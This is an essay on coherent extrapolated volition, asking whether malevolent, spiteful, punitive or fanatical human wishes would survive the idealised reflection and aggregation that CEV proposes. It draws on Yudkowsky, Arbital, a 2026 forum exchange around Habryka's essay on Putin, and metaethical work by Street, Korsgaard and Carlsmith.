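# Malevolent, spiteful and fanatical people inside a humanity-wide value extrapolation

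## What would be extrapolated, and which wishes cause the trouble

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that the system should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought longer and were closer to the people they wish to be. It should then act on the wishes that these improved versions of everyone share, rather than follow a list of moral rules or an instruction to obey. A later entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, presents CEV as a goal for people who are already extremely confident that they can make an AI pursue a complicated aim, and as far too hard for a first attempt.

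"Humanity" here means every person now alive. Yudkowsky thinks programmers have no claim to a larger say over the future than anyone else. A project that extrapolated only its own members would also give everyone it left out a motive to fight over the AI, whereas people who agree on little else might accept a procedure that includes them all. That procedure would also include people who enjoy cruelty, people who want sinners to burn forever, and people who would force their creed on others.

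### From a decision to a volition

Yudkowsky illustrates volition with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. A helper who knows where it is and hands him box A does what he said without helping him. Fred will predictably be disappointed and wish he had chosen box B.

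Extrapolated volition applies the same idea to much more than boxes. The AI would start from a detailed model of a person's mind, change the model in certain ways, and see what the changed person wants. Four phrases in the 2004 essay describe the changes.

"Knew more" covers the diamond case, where Fred would choose differently if he had the missing fact. Much ill will also depends on not knowing a fact. A man who wants his neighbour ruined because he thinks the neighbour poisoned his dog may no longer want that once he learns that the dog ate a toadstool.

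"Thought faster" covers conclusions that a person has not had time to reach, and it also stands for thinking better. Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks to reach a banana, but who would prefer a simple one with three ropes and a teddy bear after another week's thought. Arbital gives an example closer to malice, in which someone bent on revenge against a rival family gives it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time.

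The third phrase, "were more the people we wished we were", is harder, and it matters most for hatred. Fred now decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts other people and must be stopped. Yudkowsky supposes that an observer could look inside Fred's mind and find that this is a rationalisation for his hatred of Steve. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes one day to hate nobody, a hope that would grow stronger over the years. If his hatred were reduced, as he himself would wish, the extrapolated Fred would repudiate the killing and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

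The result in this example depends on Fred's own hope to hate less. If he were proud of his hatred and wished only for more nerve, the same procedure might leave his wish to kill intact or even strengthen it. Arbital replaces this phrase with greater self-knowledge and, to some degree, greater self-control, but acknowledges that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person ought to control the others. The outcome for someone divided between cruelty and conscience would depend mostly on the answer.

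The last change, "had grown up farther together", is social. People shape one another, so Yudkowsky wanted the AI to model how they would go on living and arguing together, rather than who each would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell. This was partly for accuracy and partly to include the social forces that make people nicer. The AI could leave out some other forces, such as the pull of the most appealing trash-talk television. It is hard to say in advance how much this would change a hostile wish, or whether, for example, years among neighbours of another faith would soften a zealot.

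Another line of the formula says that a person's volition should draw only on the desires that the person would want it to draw on. The AI therefore first determines whether Fred wants a given desire included, and only then what Fred wants. A reluctant sadist could exclude his sadism this way, though a zealot might try to exclude his doubts. The remaining wishes must still agree with other people's before the AI acts on them, which is why the volition is called "coherent". The LessWrong forum's article *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* records Yudkowsky's remark that the word means only that the AI should act on the coherent parts of an extrapolated volition, not that the volition will be coherent.

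Nobody could carry out such an extrapolation with certainty, and Yudkowsky proposed three admittedly ad hoc measures of the difficulty. Spread is unpredictability. If the best forecast gives a 30 per cent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, that person's volition about bananas is spread out. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want the banana if they got it but would complain indignantly if they didn't. Distance is how far the extrapolated wish lies from the present self, or how hard it would be to explain to that self. Fred would accept box B at once, so the distance is short. Sparing Steve lies at medium distance, since Fred might need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At long distance the present person cannot understand the wish at all, as when unimaginably remote future selves place a huge value on cheesecake for no reason anyone today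 could follow.

### Which wishes cause the trouble

Suppose a ruler tortures a captured rival. He may do it to frighten other rivals, because he enjoys it, because he could never bear the rival's good fortune, or because he hates this one man. He may think that traitors or heretics deserve pain. Or he may only want information and not care what getting it does to the prisoner. The act looks much the same to an onlooker in each case, but more knowledge and longer thought would affect these motives quite differently.

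Cruelty as a means to power is the mildest case for CEV, despite the harm it has done, because it is not a hostile preference, which is a wish for someone else to be harmed for its own sake. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, argues that much of what looks like evil in dictators comes with the position. A ruler who depends on a small circle of supporters has to buy off cronies, crush rivals and hold down the population, whatever that ruler would privately prefer. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would not need to do these things. In the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the dangers that zealots pose to the far future, one contributor makes a similar point about "pure conquerors", who have no reason to inflict extreme suffering for its own sake and would in principle be open to reflection and compromise.

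The two are hard to tell apart. Thane Ruthenis, replying to Habryka, thinks that plenty of people enjoy having others in their power and get a separate thrill from terrorising them, which adoration and respect don't provide. If so, some of what looks like statecraft is a sadistic preference, a wish for others to suffer because one enjoys it. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus likewise warns of malevolent people who intrinsically enjoy inflicting suffering. Such a person need not be mistaken about anything, since the sadist correctly believes that the victim is in pain.

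Spite is easy to confuse with sadism. A spiteful preference is a wish that others be worse off, even if this also harms oneself, and it does not require anyone to feel pain. A man who burns his own hay so that the fire will spread to his neighbour's barn may be satisfied if the neighbour loses the barn but takes it calmly, whereas a sadist would want the neighbour to suffer.

Hatred of a particular person is usually a form of spite or a desire for punishment, but it needs separate treatment because the number of victims seems fixed. Habryka imagines that someone who hates a man called Bob gains possession of the universe. The hater can keep Bob on the old Earth and torture him forever, and do the same to thousands of other enemies, while leaving nearly everything else for better uses. Habryka thinks only someone with unusual views about decision theory and other people's values would make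 trillions of copies of Bob. Another commenter doubts that hatred is so calculating. They suggest that an obsessive hater may be infuriated that Bob isn't suffering more, however much he suffers, and may want more copies of him once his pain is at its maximum. Habryka replies that this sounds more like a dysfunctional loop than something a person would endorse on reflection. So even when hatred has a particular target, the limit on the harm depends on the kind of hatred.

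Punitive preferences, which look more respectable, are wishes that wrongdoers suffer because they deserve it, whether or not the suffering prevents anything. These wishes can depend on facts, such as whether the accused did it, what the accused intended, and perhaps whether anyone could have acted otherwise. But a person could learn every fact about a crime and still believe that wrongdoing merits suffering.

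A fanatical preference is a wish, which its holder treats as beyond revision, to impose a creed or to punish those who reject it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists the features that history's most destructive ideologies shared: certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a readiness to use any means, including brutal violence. It counts such fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. Fanatical preferences overlap with punitive ones but can target more people. As Althaus points out, fanatics may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, and "wrongdoers" may mean everyone outside the ideology, which is most people. Thomas Cederborg (2023) describes a thought experiment in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* about a tiny group of such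 people, who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as possible. Cederborg stipulates that they hold this wish as a moral position, much as many believers have held that heretics deserve eternal torment, and are not bluffing to gain an advantage.

Such a wish may not depend on a factual belief, even if it seems to. Ruthenis replied to Habryka that a zealot who wants people in hell because God wants them there might still want this after learning that there is no God. By then, the zealot may have come to believe that a just world includes hell.

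Indifference to victims can produce results as bad as any of these, even without hostility. Yudkowsky imagines that only a fifth of humanity cares about being nice. The other four fifths would not vote to torture themselves, but they might well accept a rule that anyone with computing power may do anything with it, including creating innocent sentient beings and torturing them. The rule would harm none of the voters, and its victims would have no vote because they do not exist yet. Arbital has a version in which most people would cheerfully legalise owning artificial minds as slaves, provided that they were among the owners. Habryka expects less suffering from mere carelessness. In his view, the ideal cow for producing meat is a mass of growing muscle and fat with no mind, and other processes optimised hard enough for a single purpose would also lose the capacity to suffer. That may hold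 for meat, but it is less reassuring when owners want servants with minds.

The table gives answers to two questions about each kind of wish. The answers are judgements about the usual case, and a person may well hold several of these wishes at once.

| Kind of wish | Does it rest on a factual belief that could be false? | Would it grow with the resources available? |
|---|---|---|
| Cruelty as a means to power | Yes: that keeping power requires it | No; secure power removes the need |
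| Sadistic preference | Rarely | Probably, if more victims bring more enjoyment |
| Spiteful preference | Sometimes, as when it starts from an imagined slight | Yes, as others come to have more to lose |
| Hatred of a particular person | Often in part: what that person did | Usually not, unless the hater wants copies |
| Punitive preference | In part: who did what, and how freely | In severity and length; in number only as far as there are wrongdoers |
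| Fanatical preference | Often, but the holder refuses to revise it | Yes; most of humanity may count as guilty |
| Indifference to victims | Sometimes: that the victims cannot suffer | The harm can, as a by-product |

The first column matters for what extrapolation can do. If a wish depends on a false belief, "knew more" is enough to remove it, and nobody has to make the person kinder. If it does not, removing it depends on the other changes, above all on the person's own wish to be different, which some people may not have. A preference is reflectively stable if its holder would keep it after full information and long thought, and the wishes that depend least on factual beliefs are the most likely to be stable in this way.

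The second column is relevant to how much everyone else would lose if a wish survived extrapolation. Someone who hates only Bob wants Bob and a place to keep him. This is monstrous for Bob, but it leaves the hater with little reason to contest the rest of the future. Someone who wants more victims with every added star competes with everyone else for the whole future, and other people would give up a great deal to keep those stars from them. The worst case is a wish that no fact can undermine and no amount of resources can satisfy. Sadism and spite can both take that form, and so can fanaticism that persists after the fanatic has stopped believing the creed behind it.

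The first question is whether a hostile wish survives extrapolation. If it does, the second is whether it survives combination with other people's wishes, whether the AI acts only on strong and largely unopposed agreement or, as in parliamentary CEV, a delegate for each person bargains and votes. If it survives that too, the third is whether the designers should remove it by rule. The main texts on these questions are Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, the 2016 Arbital entry with an addition from 2023, Cederborg's posts of 2023 and January 2025, and an exchange in spring 2026, which Habryka opened in April and *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* continued on 6 May.

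## The case that knowledge and reflection would remove most malice

People often hold a grudge alongside a principle that condemns it, and keep both by not examining either closely. On the hopeful view of extrapolation, more knowledge and longer thought would lead them to examine both, and most would then give up the grudge.

### What the extrapolation finds in Fred

Yudkowsky gives two versions of Fred's wish to kill Steve. In the milder one, Fred's desire is deeply repressed and he consciously believes that murder is wrong, so killing Steve for him would not help him. In the harder one, Fred has made up his mind and passes off his hatred as concern for the people Steve hurts.

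In the harder case, the AI finds that Fred is breaking his own rule against killing out of hatred. He could resolve this by giving up the rule and keeping the hatred, but he also hopes to become a "celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody, and this counts decisively against keeping the hatred. Celestial beings are a myth of Fred's home islands, so the AI must check what will happen to the hope when he learns this. Yudkowsky supposes that it will keep deepening anyway, so the AI may model a Fred with less hatred and drop the wish that this Fred disowns.

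Fred's hope survives after he loses the false belief that came with it. A cruel wish could survive in the same way, as with Ruthenis's zealot, who still wants people in hell after learning that there is no God. Learning the truth does not by itself favour kind wishes, and Fred becomes kinder because he already wanted to be. Yudkowsky uses "human" for what people are and "humane" for what, being human, they wish they were, and he wants the extrapolation to include the humane. He warns that if someone has not decided what kind of person to be, that one uncertainty may affect millions of their other decisions, and the extrapolation may then produce a wide range of answers.

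Yudkowsky counts the sparing of Steve as a medium-distance extrapolation because the present Fred would not readily agree to it. In ordinary life, he thinks a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees should be left to decide, since people are bad at predicting one another and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. He lets the AI go further because it might have a complete readout of Fred's brain. He also suspects that the distance depends partly on what people are used to. If they routinely edited their own feelings, Fred's regret after losing his hatred would seem much like his regret on opening the wrong box.

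The examples on Arbital need fewer steps. The would-be avenger, whose enemies there are the Capulets of *Romeo and Juliet*, only needs the long talk about consequences. Another person wants to outlaw green shoes and believes this comes from the goodness of their heart. If they saw a printout of their own emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and would change their mind about the ban. The AI does not have to reduce anyone's hatred first in either example.

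Much everyday malice is probably like this. But the campaigner changes course only because they think bitterness is a bad reason for a law. Someone else might read the same printout and say they had always known they were bitter, and that people in green shoes deserved the ban. That person would have learned nothing that counted against it.

### The "rotten bastards" reply

Yudkowsky also answers a blunter doubt in the 2004 essay: if all the other humans are "no-good rotten bastards", why would their extrapolated wishes be any better? He asks what the speaker is comparing them with. People who call humanity rotten usually have something nicer in mind, and a human brain came up with it. Typically, the critic imagines something dreadful that people might want and recoils from it. Yudkowsky says extrapolation would work through the part of the critic that recoils rather than the part that imagined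 the dreadful thing.

He gives much the same answer to the idea of extrapolating people's compassion but not their hatred. Anyone who suggests this has already judged compassion good and hatred bad. That judgement is part of their wish to be a better person, so the AI can find it there and the programmers don't need to list approved emotions.

This shows that decency would not have to come from outside humanity, but it shows much less about any given person. When a woman calls her neighbour a sadist, her disgust is evidence of her own standards. The neighbour may not share them, or he may feel a little of the same disgust and enjoy being cruel anyway. He may know exactly what is wrong with cruelty when he is the victim, yet have no wish to spare anyone else. The extrapolation of his wishes starts from his mind, and her standards can affect it only through the influence the two would have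 on each other as they "grew up farther together".

Yudkowsky admits that the fact that a critic has a standard does not logically guarantee a better outcome, and he asks what would happen if only a few people wished to be better strongly enough for the extrapolation to look past their nastiness. He thinks this unlikely because the wish seems to him culturally universal. But he calls his own grounds "worthless reasoning" and points out that the worse half of humanity seldom gets interviewed for the history books. This doubt leads him to imagine a planet where only a fifth of people care about being nice, which he calls a real possibility under CEV as he then understood it. Elsewhere in the essay he writes that extrapolating volition seeks out the light in human nature, then adds "I think" and says he isn't sure.

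Arbital's stricter version of the worry supposes that 90 per cent of people are selfish at the core, so that any reasonable extrapolation would leave them content to create artificial people and hurt them. If so, extrapolating more carefully will not help. How many people wish to be better, and how strongly, is a factual question that nobody can answer by asking where moral standards come from.

### Putin with nothing left to fear

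Oliver Habryka's April 2026 essay, *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, considers the extrapolated volition of a single person. Habryka imagines that Putin has everything he wants, has no rivals to fear, and can learn any fact and make himself wiser. He thinks the future Putin would then choose would probably be pretty good, and in any case better than an empty universe or the result of extrapolating a random non-human mammal or a current chatbot left to itself.

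Habryka guesses that the vast majority of people, including bad ones, would want a world of fulfilled beings who are happy in specifically human ways. He does not believe that all minds become good as they become wise, and he allows that even humans may end up with radically different values. He is arguing partly against people who would rather race to build AI than risk a future shaped by Xi Jinping's values.

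Habryka argues that dictators are cruel mainly to stay in power. If so, a Putin who faced no threats would be a different kind of person from a Putin with more power. Habryka doubts that Putin loves lying, faking elections or getting rid of disloyal generals. Putin probably does love being admired, but people don't have to suffer to admire him, and their suffering may even make the admiration slightly less enjoyable.

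The obvious counterexample is Ruthenis's kind of tyrant, who enjoys the terror itself. Another commenter claimed to know many such people, especially among winners of scholarships that select for "leadership potential". By this account, they relish crushing other people's wills and boast of being "cold-blooded killers" at work and in amateur sport. Such boasting is weak evidence of what anyone would want after long reflection, but it does show that these people, unlike Fred, admire ruthlessness in themselves.

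A third commenter thought that using harsh methods changes a person's aims. Someone who has needed ruthlessness for decades may come to value it, and would then defend it after the need had gone. Habryka answered that reflection works against this, because people get bored, imagine how things might have gone otherwise, and try not to build their values on accidents of their own history. This is a fair description of how a thoughtful person handles a habit they are neutral about, but it is less convincing for a trait they are proud of. Another commenter pointed out that Stalin's paranoia was how he prevented a palace coup, so it may be impossible to remove the paranoia and still have the same man.

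There is a little historical evidence. Kaj Sotala, also in the comments, observed that Stalin and the Kim dynasty in North Korea became more brutal and stranger as the checks on their power disappeared, the opposite of what one would expect from Habryka's explanation. But a commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* looked at hereditary rulers who lived under fairly little pressure and judged that about half ruled well, while nobles captured the rest and turned them against the interests of commoners. Another commenter there wondered whether the story of the good king with bad advisers was just one that suited kings. None of these rulers was as safe as Habryka's imagined Putin. Stalin could still have been poisoned, so his later cruelty might have come from fear, a taste for cruelty, or both.

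Habryka also thinks that people judge their enemies to be worse than they are. Every nation portrays its rivals' leaders as villains, much as true-crime podcasts exaggerate how depraved their subjects are, and people who know of one bad trait in someone assume all the others. He thinks that reaching the top of an autocracy selects somewhat for wickedness but mostly for competence. He puts Putin at roughly the 90th percentile of evil, and suspects that anyone who expects Putin to fill the universe with people to terrorise is just generating evil-sounding sentences.

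This is a good reason to discount lurid claims about particular men, but it does not show how bad the worst people are. Habryka believes that psychopathy, like most things in biology, lies on a spectrum, and he doubts that anyone has zero concern for all other people. Steven Byrnes replied that the spectrum runs from compassion through callous indifference to pleasure in another's misfortune, so its existence is no reason for optimism. Another participant cited prosecutions of people who use online threats to make children hurt themselves, and who tell one another how much they enjoy it. Habryka guessed that sadism does not drive those crimes, but said he had not gone into the details. Psychologists have measured how common it is to enjoy other people's suffering, and their measurements are better evidence than either man's impression.

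### Friends, subjects and minds that would not suffer

Habryka argues that powerful people also have friends and that their days are mostly full of ordinary concerns. They love particular people and want them to do well, they find many of the same things beautiful as everyone else does, and if they are patriotic they want their country to prosper. If they had the whole cosmos at their disposal, they would use most of it for things like these.

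Ruthenis imagined a more selfish ruler who might have no interest in founding a civilisation among the stars. He might store nearly all the available resources to prolong his own life, and keep a small circle of people around him who lived and died at his whim. There would then be about as much terror as flourishing. Habryka replied that the great majority of people want children and grandchildren, and that this alone would eventually fill the cosmos with people.

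That helps, but his case also needs good wishes to grow with the resources while bad ones stay small. Affection for friends is as limited as hatred of known enemies, so a man with thirty friends and thirty enemies would not obviously leave a good world behind him. A wish for endless descendants could grow with the resources, but it is less clear that a ruler who wanted descendants would leave them free.

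A ruler might create multitudes of people to worship him or be conquered. Habryka expects that minds designed purely for such a role would probably not suffer, for the same reason that his ideal meat cow has no mind. Suffering probably exists because it served a purpose in evolution, and a mind made from scratch for some other purpose would not inherit it. If these minds did suffer, the ruler would need only a minuscule amount of concern to design the suffering out, and Habryka thinks a human with an intact mind is unlikely to lack even that.

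One commenter answered that a minuscule concern is enough to prevent suffering only when doing so requires giving up almost nothing and no other motive conflicts with it. Someone who loved authentic wilderness and cared little about animals might fill planets with both, and the animals would suffer as wild animals do now. Habryka responded to worries about indifference by asking why anyone would create many copies of beings they do not care about. This person would do so because they want the wilderness, and the animals come with it.

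I think another objection in the thread has received too little notice. Habryka assumes that a ruler who wants subjects to terrorise will settle for efficient imitations that feel nothing, but that one who wants happy people around him will insist on real people with full inner lives. If crude imitations can satisfy the first ruler, they might satisfy the second too, and the universe would then hold very little of value.

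One partial defence is that people usually love their friends and children as particular people and would not accept imitations. But some people may want real victims for a similar reason.

### Does a sadist want the power or the feeling?

One participant in the thread suggested that people enjoy dominating others because of the feeling it gives them. If so, a machine could give them an even stronger version of that feeling without anyone being dominated. As evidence, the commenter said that a sadist who started to feel awful every time would probably stop.

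A reply objected that this reasoning turns every preference into a wish for pleasure, and implies that most people would choose "wireheading", the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, which few seem to want. The first commenter replied that people stop watching a film when it no longer entertains them, but parents go on caring for a child through long stretches that are no fun. Lording it over others seemed to them more like watching films, but they were not sure enough to bet the fate of the world on it.

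The test shows less than it appears to, because enjoyment can be a condition of wanting something without being the thing wanted. A mountaineer who stopped enjoying climbing might give it up, yet still refuse a drug that gave him the feeling of having reached the summit. The essay *Understanding Sadism* defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering in a given context, and distinguishes it from behaviour that only looks sadistic. On that definition, people who would accept the feeling without the suffering are not sadists, and extrapolation could give them what they want without harming anyone. Those who do fit the definition need a real victim. The AI could not satisfy them with convincing actors, because an extrapolated sadist knows everything relevant, including that the actors felt nothing.

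### How large revenge would grow

Habryka calls eternal revenge the strongest argument he has heard against his view. He answers that the harm outweighs the good only if the hater creates new victims.

Sotala could imagine people who would. One is the obsessive hater for whom no amount of pain is enough. Another is the person who hurts others because it is funny. A mild example is locking characters in a basement in the computer game *The Sims*. A more serious one is posting flashing images on a forum for people with epilepsy. With unlimited power, such a person might make a trillion copies of Bob precisely because nobody could have any reason to.

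Habryka called the obsessive hater's state a dysfunctional loop that people would not endorse. Sotala agreed that some haters would be glad to be rid of it, but thought others would correctly see that letting go of their hatred would mean less pain for Bob, and would steer their reflection to keep it. This is a serious difficulty for the view that reflection would remove most malice, because clearer thinking would help these people preserve their hatred. The May 2026 reply makes a related point about Hitler, whose extrapolation might depend on which he gained first, knowledge or control over his own mind.

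Another commenter argued that people who enjoy torture would find depth and variety in it, and would want new forms of it just as others want new art. Habryka conceded that an active taste for torture is a much harder case than hatred of particular people, but he thinks it is extremely rare and guessed that there is about a 3 per cent chance that Putin has it. In the discussion of *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a commenter also distinguished revenge on known enemies from cruelty that scales with population, and guessed that fewer than 5 per cent of people would want large-scale suffering on reflection.

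Accepting limited revenge requires further assumptions about value. Several participants thought that torturing even one person for eternity would be worse than having no future at all. Habryka asked whether they would refuse a wonderful life that included a tenth of a second of torture every ten thousand years. One of them replied that the comparison works only if endless torture is no worse than the same amount of pain spread over scattered instants, and if one person's happiness can make up for another's agony. Someone who rejects either assumption can accept all of Habryka's claims about psychology and still fear the result.

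### How sure Habryka is

In answer to Ruthenis, Habryka put his confidence in Putin's case at more than 90 per cent. He based this on two arguments that he did not consider enormously strong. The first is that a wish to terrorise people would probably not grow with the resources available, and the second is that the ideal victim would probably not be a mind that suffers. Both arguments concern how much harm a surviving wish would do, so the figure is not an estimate of how often reflection removes malice.

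Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that Putin would reflect at all. People dislike changing their minds, and may ignore an AI that tells them they have been wrong or wicked. Habryka thought that a man who understands the value of intelligence was unlikely to stay as he is for centuries. Another commenter replied that such a man could become far cleverer without ever questioning his values. Whether someone would choose to reflect matters a great deal if a dictator gains control of a superintelligence, but less for CEV, where the AI works out what people would want if they reflected, whether or not they ever would.

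Habryka concedes that some minds would plausibly ruin the future through cruelty. He thinks this requires fanatical devotion to a belief system or vision, and that such devotion is at odds with holding power, because people with badly broken minds would not succeed in fiercely competitive positions. Sotala replied that a ruler may need to stay sane only while gaining power.

The concession is more damaging for CEV than for Putin. Competition for office may keep broken and fanatical minds out of power, but an extrapolation of all humanity includes everyone. Habryka argues that such minds are rare enough for any one individual to be a good bet. Even if only one person in a thousand had such a mind, there would be about eight million of them among the people whose wishes the AI has to combine.

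## The case that some malice would survive full reflection

Extrapolation corrects a person's beliefs and makes their wishes consistent. Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume think someone could go through both changes and still want other people to suffer. Their standard example is an idealised version of Caligula, the notoriously cruel Roman emperor. This Caligula wants to maximise other people's suffering, knows every relevant fact, reasons perfectly and has no wish that conflicts with his aim. Allan Gibbard devised the example, and Sharon Street included this Caligula among her "ideally coherent eccentrics".

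### Consistent, well informed and cruel

The argument is that learning facts helps people get what they want but doesn't settle what to want for its own sake. Consistency rules out some combinations of wishes, such as wanting the same man both dead and alive, but no single wish. So if someone's one overriding aim is to make others suffer, and they correct every mistake and contradiction in their thinking, they end up with a better plan for causing suffering.

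Street goes further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), she holds that a person's reasons depend on the values they start from, so the coherent Caligula has reason to torture people for fun. One reader of the philosophy blogger exapologist (2013) liked much of Street's theory but saw a potential difficulty here, and noted that part of her answer is to put aside linguistic intuitions. Joe Carlsmith makes a related point in his 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*. A decent person can use "should" in a sense in which a creature with alien aims shouldn't pursue them, but this doesn't change the creature. CEV would still have to deal with what Caligula wants, whatever other people call it.

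The example proves only that such a mind is possible. It doesn't show how often information and consistency fail to produce kindness. Caligula has a single aim and no inner conflict, whereas Carlsmith describes real people's beliefs, values and habits as a jumbled mess. A sadist who also loves his daughter and is sometimes ashamed of himself has other wishes that reflection could strengthen.

Christine Korsgaard, who follows Immanuel Kant, denies that Caligula could be coherent. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. When they decide that it does, they treat their choice as making an end worth pursuing, and so they value their own capacity to reason. Korsgaard argues that they must then value the same capacity in everyone or contradict themselves. A mafioso fails this test because he can't justify his conduct by principles that apply to everyone.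 If she is right, an AI that removed Caligula's contradictions would also remove his cruelty.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her critics reply that a condition of something's value need not be valuable itself. For example, hunger makes a meal worth eating, but few people would call hunger valuable. Caligula could also accept that his own reasoning matters to him but deny that anyone else's does. He has more motive to resist the step from his own reasoning to other people's than any other step in the argument.

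James Lenman, a Humean like Street, wants to rule out torture for fun but doesn't think Caligula's fault lies in how he reflects. He thinks people rule it out by deliberating together in a lasting community, and he regards a Caligula as a sign of political collapse. This is close to Yudkowsky's phrase "had grown up farther together". But if Lenman is right, extrapolating Caligula alone might never reform him, and a community could reject his wish without persuading him to give it up.

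### Would understanding pain be enough?

A more psychological reply is that anyone who fully understood another person's pain would want it to stop. One participant in the discussion of *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* suspected that most evil comes from hurt or from failing to understand something. People may hate because they feel unsafe, or because someone else's success damages their self-worth. Some can stand up for themselves only if they stop seeing their opponent as a person. The participant thought even Putin might become a saint if he gained the right kinds of understanding in the right order, but called this an intuition and could not yet make it precise. Another participant answered that these causes do not apply at all to most psychopaths.

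Street later drew on Buddhism to explore a route from reflection to compassion. Anyone who is attached to something can lose it, so everyone faces the problem of loss. She proposes solving it by identifying with pure awareness, a point of view that belongs to nobody in particular and from which there is nothing to lose. To show that this would lead Caligula to compassion, she would need to establish that it is the best or only solution. Her critics also worry that such an impersonal standpoint would alienate people from their own lives.

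"Understanding" in this argument can mean knowing how much a victim suffers or feeling that suffering as one's own. A torturer may already know exactly how much something hurts, and may need to know it to do his work. Feeling the victim's pain as his own would probably stop almost anyone, but an AI that made him feel it would be giving him empathy as well as information. Whether the AI may do that depends on what counts as an improvement.

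### Who decides what counts as an improvement

Carlsmith examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. He finds full information the most convincing part of the ideal. It helps people avoid some mistakes by their own standards. Someone who wants a puppy to be happy, for instance, has no reason to take it to the park if the puppy is really a robot that feels nothing. Carlsmith thinks this justification is too narrow, but he has some sympathy for another, that a fully informed person has nothing left to learn from the world and must decide the rest alone. Supporters of the view often add empathy, a vivid imagination or a calm mood to the ideal. Carlsmith asks why anyone should prefer what they value when calm to what they value when agitated, if there is no independent truth about value for calm reflection to reveal. A designer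 who adds empathy to the extrapolation has already made a moral choice, so some of the kindness in the result comes from the designer.

The AI could let the person choose which desires to keep, as Yudkowsky does with "more the people we wished we were". Carlsmith gives the example of Harriet, who has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, but wishes she didn't. Under this rule, her wish to be rid of the desire wins. Carlsmith asks why it should, since both are desires and one just happens to be about the other. The same rule would also work against kindness, since some malevolent people, as Althaus notes, regard empathy as weakness. If such a man felt an occasional pang of pity and wished he didn't, the AI would have as much reason to remove his pity as Harriet's sadism.

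Carlsmith thinks it would be circular for the AI to ask instead what kind of idealisation people would choose once they were idealised, and that this test is too easy to pass. Anyone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make them describe the brainwashing as seeing the light. A terrible process can therefore produce a reflectively stable preference. The coherent Caligula would approve of the reflection that produced him, just as a saint would.

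### When hell outlives God

Many zealots would resemble Caligula only if their malice outlasted the factual beliefs behind it. Suppose a man wants sinners to burn because he believes God commands it. If he learned there was no God, he would have no reason left to want it. Another man began with the same belief, but after years of sermons he cannot picture a just world without a hell. We could tell them apart by asking what they would want if God pardoned everyone. The first man would accept the pardon, while the second would think God had made a mistake.

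Ruthenis's zealot is the second kind, and Ruthenis thinks secular hatred can work the same way. Someone who hates an ethnic group may want a world without it, or may feel that the right world is one where it exists and suffers.

A commenter mocked this idea by applying it to people who want to help others. By the same reasoning, they would want a world full of suffering so that they had someone to rescue. But wanting to help anyone who suffers is different from wanting there to be sufferers to help, and it is fully satisfied when nobody suffers. A wish to punish anyone who sins might likewise be satisfied by a world without sinners. A zealot with this conditional wish would not need the AI to create people for hell. He could still endanger people already alive, since he may think that most of them are sinners.

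Another participant argued that learning the truth might not force a zealot to revise anything, because the zealot could have the power to make the creed true. If a superintelligence remade the universe according to one person's wishes, that person would in effect become a god. Someone who used to believe that God was content to send people to hell could now think, correctly, that such a god exists. If the creed required that God had been crucified and resurrected, the new god could arrange to have that experience too.

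This fits a dictator in control of an AI better than it fits CEV, which gives no single person godlike power. But an extrapolated zealot could still want the AI to build a hell. Under the "knew more" condition, he would learn that hell doesn't exist, but that would give him no reason to stop wanting one.

Habryka replied that the vast majority of people with intact minds would not choose to keep false beliefs that had major implications for the future, because true beliefs are extremely useful and people know this. He found zealotry about hell frightening, but thought someone who knew everything about the world would need an extraordinary commitment to go on believing in hell. He suggested a simple survey to find out how many people would prefer to hold many false beliefs.

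That is a good answer to someone whose wish depends on God's command, but a much weaker one to someone who sees hell as part of justice, because his wish no longer depends on a false belief.

Habryka also argued that most fanatics could change their views. He thinks people tend to be fundamentalists because those around them are, and that very few would hold out for the rest of their lives if their neighbours began to disagree. Another participant replied that some ideologies keep the social setting stable enough that their members never face such disagreement, and that some believers have no "line of retreat", so anything hurts less than changing their minds. The outcome of CEV may depend on whom the AI models the zealot growing up with, because his certainty could last indefinitely among a few thousand fellow believers but might weaken over a life spent among everyone else.

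### Hitler, before and after learning history

*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, the May 2026 reply to Habryka, starts with a problem about the order in which a person changes. In its example, Hitler gains perfect knowledge and perfect control over his own mind at different times.

If the anti-Semite first learns economics, sociology and psychology, he discovers that Jews did not cause the things he blamed on them. He is embarrassed, gives up his anti-Semitism and erases everyone's memory of it. If he gains self-control first, he notices that learning might change his values, and is horrified that it might make him more like the Jews. He therefore gives himself blond hair and blue eyes, and fixes Nazi ideals in his mind so that nothing he learns later can remove them. He eventually knows everything in both cases, but in the second he still hates Jews.

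The writer doubts that putting knowledge first is a sufficient remedy. Someone who receives perfect knowledge while still reasoning badly may interpret it all in favour of what they already believe. Improving their reasoning first would prevent this, but that is already a change to their mind.

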